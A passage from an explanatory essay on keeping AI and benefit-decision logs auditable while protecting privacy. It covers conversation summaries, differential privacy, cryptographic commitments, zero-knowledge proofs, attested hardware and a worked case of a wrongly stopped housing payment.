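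Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations through summaries. Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that they identified nobody, but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

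Anthropic considers it impractical for an attacker to plant conversations, because it samples at random from a huge number of chats and publishes the sampling dates only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that the audit did not consider such an attacker. The audit is good evidence that someone who only reads the published summaries will struggle to identify a user, but little evidence about someone who also plants chats. A sample of 250,000 should still make that attack hard.

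*Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with a formal guarantee, based on differential privacy. Roughly, this limits the evidence ratio for any published result to e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. The coin-toss survey about bribes allowed a ratio of 3, or an ε of about 1.1. Annamalai and colleagues tested *Urania* with an ε of 25, which allows a ratio of about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee gave almost no protection. Even so, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 48% with the Claude models. A smaller ε would protect people better but make the summaries less useful, and the summaries already missed topics at weak privacy settings.

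Summaries are also weak evidence. Anthropic admits that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. If researchers ask the model to find a fault in every conversation, it will find one. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. An overseer can use a summary to decide where to look, but not to establish what a chatbot told a particular customer. The provider may also still keep the conversations, so a summary protects people's privacy only from those who see the summary alone.

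For decisions such as stopped payments, statistics can replace written summaries. Zaccour and colleagues found in simulated audits that totals with random noise added could still show accurately whether an algorithm disadvantaged a group. These totals couldn't explain the cause. To investigate that, they recommend secure environments where researchers can analyse the real records remotely.

### Checking a rule without seeing the data

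Sometimes an investigator needs only the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an employee approved every stopped payment. Bluemke and colleagues compare this to showing a driving licence in a bar. The barman needs to know only that the customer is old enough, but the licence also shows a name and address. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else.

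A simpler technique, the cryptographic commitment, gives an idea of how this is possible. Suppose the marketplace made refunds of €480, €35 and €120 in one day and wants to show an auditor that its log matches the payment service's total, without revealing the individual amounts. For each amount m, it picks a secret random number r and publishes:

C = g^m × h^r

Here g and h are fixed public numbers, in a kind of arithmetic where nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent from a power. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product of the three commitments is a commitment to the total, €635. The marketplace reveals the total and the sum of its three random numbers. The auditor puts these into the formula and checks that the result equals the product.

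Commitments also work well when data must be erased. Once the marketplace has deleted m and r, the published number fits every possible amount equally well, so nobody could recover the right one from it, even with unlimited computing power. The EDPB calls such a leftover commitment "useless", which is the desired result here.

Totals can still match when errors cancel out, such as a missing refund of €480 and an invented one for the same amount. A full zero-knowledge proof can test a more detailed rule, for example that every refund above €200 has an approval for the same amount and card. But producing the proof takes far more computing than checking the rule directly. The rule also has to be precise enough for a program to check, so no proof can establish that a chatbot's mortgage advice was sensible. A proof about a log can't cover an event that was never logged, as Zhao's argument about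 the eleventh email showed.

Attested hardware can run more complicated checks with less computation. An isolated part of the processor hashes the program it is about to run and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The investigator checks the signed hash to confirm that this is the program both sides agreed on. The program then reads the log and releases only its answer.

Everyone has to trust the chip's maker, and the seal can fail. In 2018 researchers showed that the Foreshadow attack could extract signing keys from Intel processors, which would let an attacker vouch for a program that never ran. The answers can also reveal too much. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so anyone can work out that the one remaining user was highly frustrated. An investigator who asks many overlapping questions can single people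 out in the same way, so the system has to limit the questions or add noise to the answers.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it keeps for an investigator | What it still exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter retention for content | Who did what and when; content only for recent events | Habits and contacts that show in event data |
| Automatic hold | Content of the decisions that trigger it | The same people's content, for longer |
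| Pseudonyms | Each code's history, and a name if the table's holder agrees | People whose history or words identify them |
| Hash in the log, content under its own key | Proof that a file is unaltered, until someone destroys the key | The file, to anyone with the key; after erasure, only the event data |
| Split keys | Any file that enough parties agree to open | Opened files, or all files if enough parties collude |
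| Access log | Who opened which file, and why | Details of staff's work and of who is under investigation |
| Automatic summaries | Patterns across many conversations, but no proof about any one | Rare details that slip through, and the chats if the provider keeps them |
| Proofs and attested hardware | A reliable answer to a precise question | The answer, and what people can infer from many answers |

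### A wrongly stopped payment

The AI Act's logging duties will cover systems that decide on public benefits from December 2027. Suppose that by 2028 the office has combined several of these designs. It keeps event data under pseudonyms for two years. It keeps content for 30 days, or for a year after a benefit cut. Each decision has its own content file and its own key, and the office has split each key among the five parties. The log holds a salted hash of each file, and the ombudsman receives the log's latest hash every evening.

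On 3 March the office stops Nora's housing benefit of €640 a month. The log entry gives her code, model version 3.1, the reason "household income above limit" and an employee's approval one minute later. The system mistakenly counted the wages of Tomas, a lodger who moved out in January, because an old address record still listed him at her flat.

On 15 May Tomas, a former claimant, asks the office to erase his data. His benefit ended in December, when he found a job, and he doesn't want to appeal. The office destroys the key and salt for the content file for that decision. It keeps the event data for now, because the AI Act requires at least six months of logs, and tells him why.

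Tomas's wages also appear in the content file for Nora's decision. If the office had used one key for all the data about each person, deleting that key to erase his data would have destroyed her evidence before she knew she needed it. Her file survives because each decision has its own key. The office can probably refuse to erase his wages from her file, because Nora can still appeal and the GDPR allows organisations to keep data needed for legal claims. It should tell Tomas that it is keeping this data and not use it for anything else.

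Nora complains on 3 July, after missing four payments worth €2,560. The log entry doesn't show whose income the system counted, so the complaints unit, the ombudsman and the claimants' association agree to open her file. In it they find the wages and old address of Tomas, a former lodger. The file's hash matches the log, so nobody has changed the file since March. The office pays Nora what it owes her. She needs to know that the system counted a former lodger's wages, but not how much he earned.

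With a plain 30-day limit, the file would have been deleted by early April. The office could have looked up the records again, but somebody might have corrected Tomas's address by then. In that case, the office would have found nothing wrong, and Nora would have struggled to show what had happened in March.

The same fault has probably hurt other people. Suppose the event data show that version 3.1 stopped 60 payments that spring because of household income. Opening all the files would expose 60 households. Instead, the five parties could have a program on attested hardware compare the dates of each lodger's wages and address, and release only the codes of the doubtful cases. The organisation that holds the table could then contact those claimants, most of whom may not know of the office's mistake.

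### Decisions that no design can make

Nora's file survived because someone had decided years earlier that records of stopped payments mattered more than records of unchanged ones. The same decision led the office to delete the evidence needed by the claimant whose rent rose. Encryption cannot recover deleted content, and keeping everything in case it matters would mean storing the 120,000 files again.

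Somebody also has to choose who may open the record. If the office controlled three of the five shares, it could read any file, but if it controlled none, three outsiders could open claimants' files without its knowledge. The office understands its system best, but it shouldn't make these choices alone because it has to answer for mistakes. A legislature or regulator could set minimum requirements and consult claimants about the rest.

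The office could find out what the rules miss by keeping a random 1% of its routine files for a year, which would add fewer than 1,200 files to its store. Auditors could use the sample to estimate how often "no change" was the wrong answer, and the office could then extend the hold to the kinds of cases that go wrong most often. The sample would help the claimant whose rent rose only if it happened to include her file.
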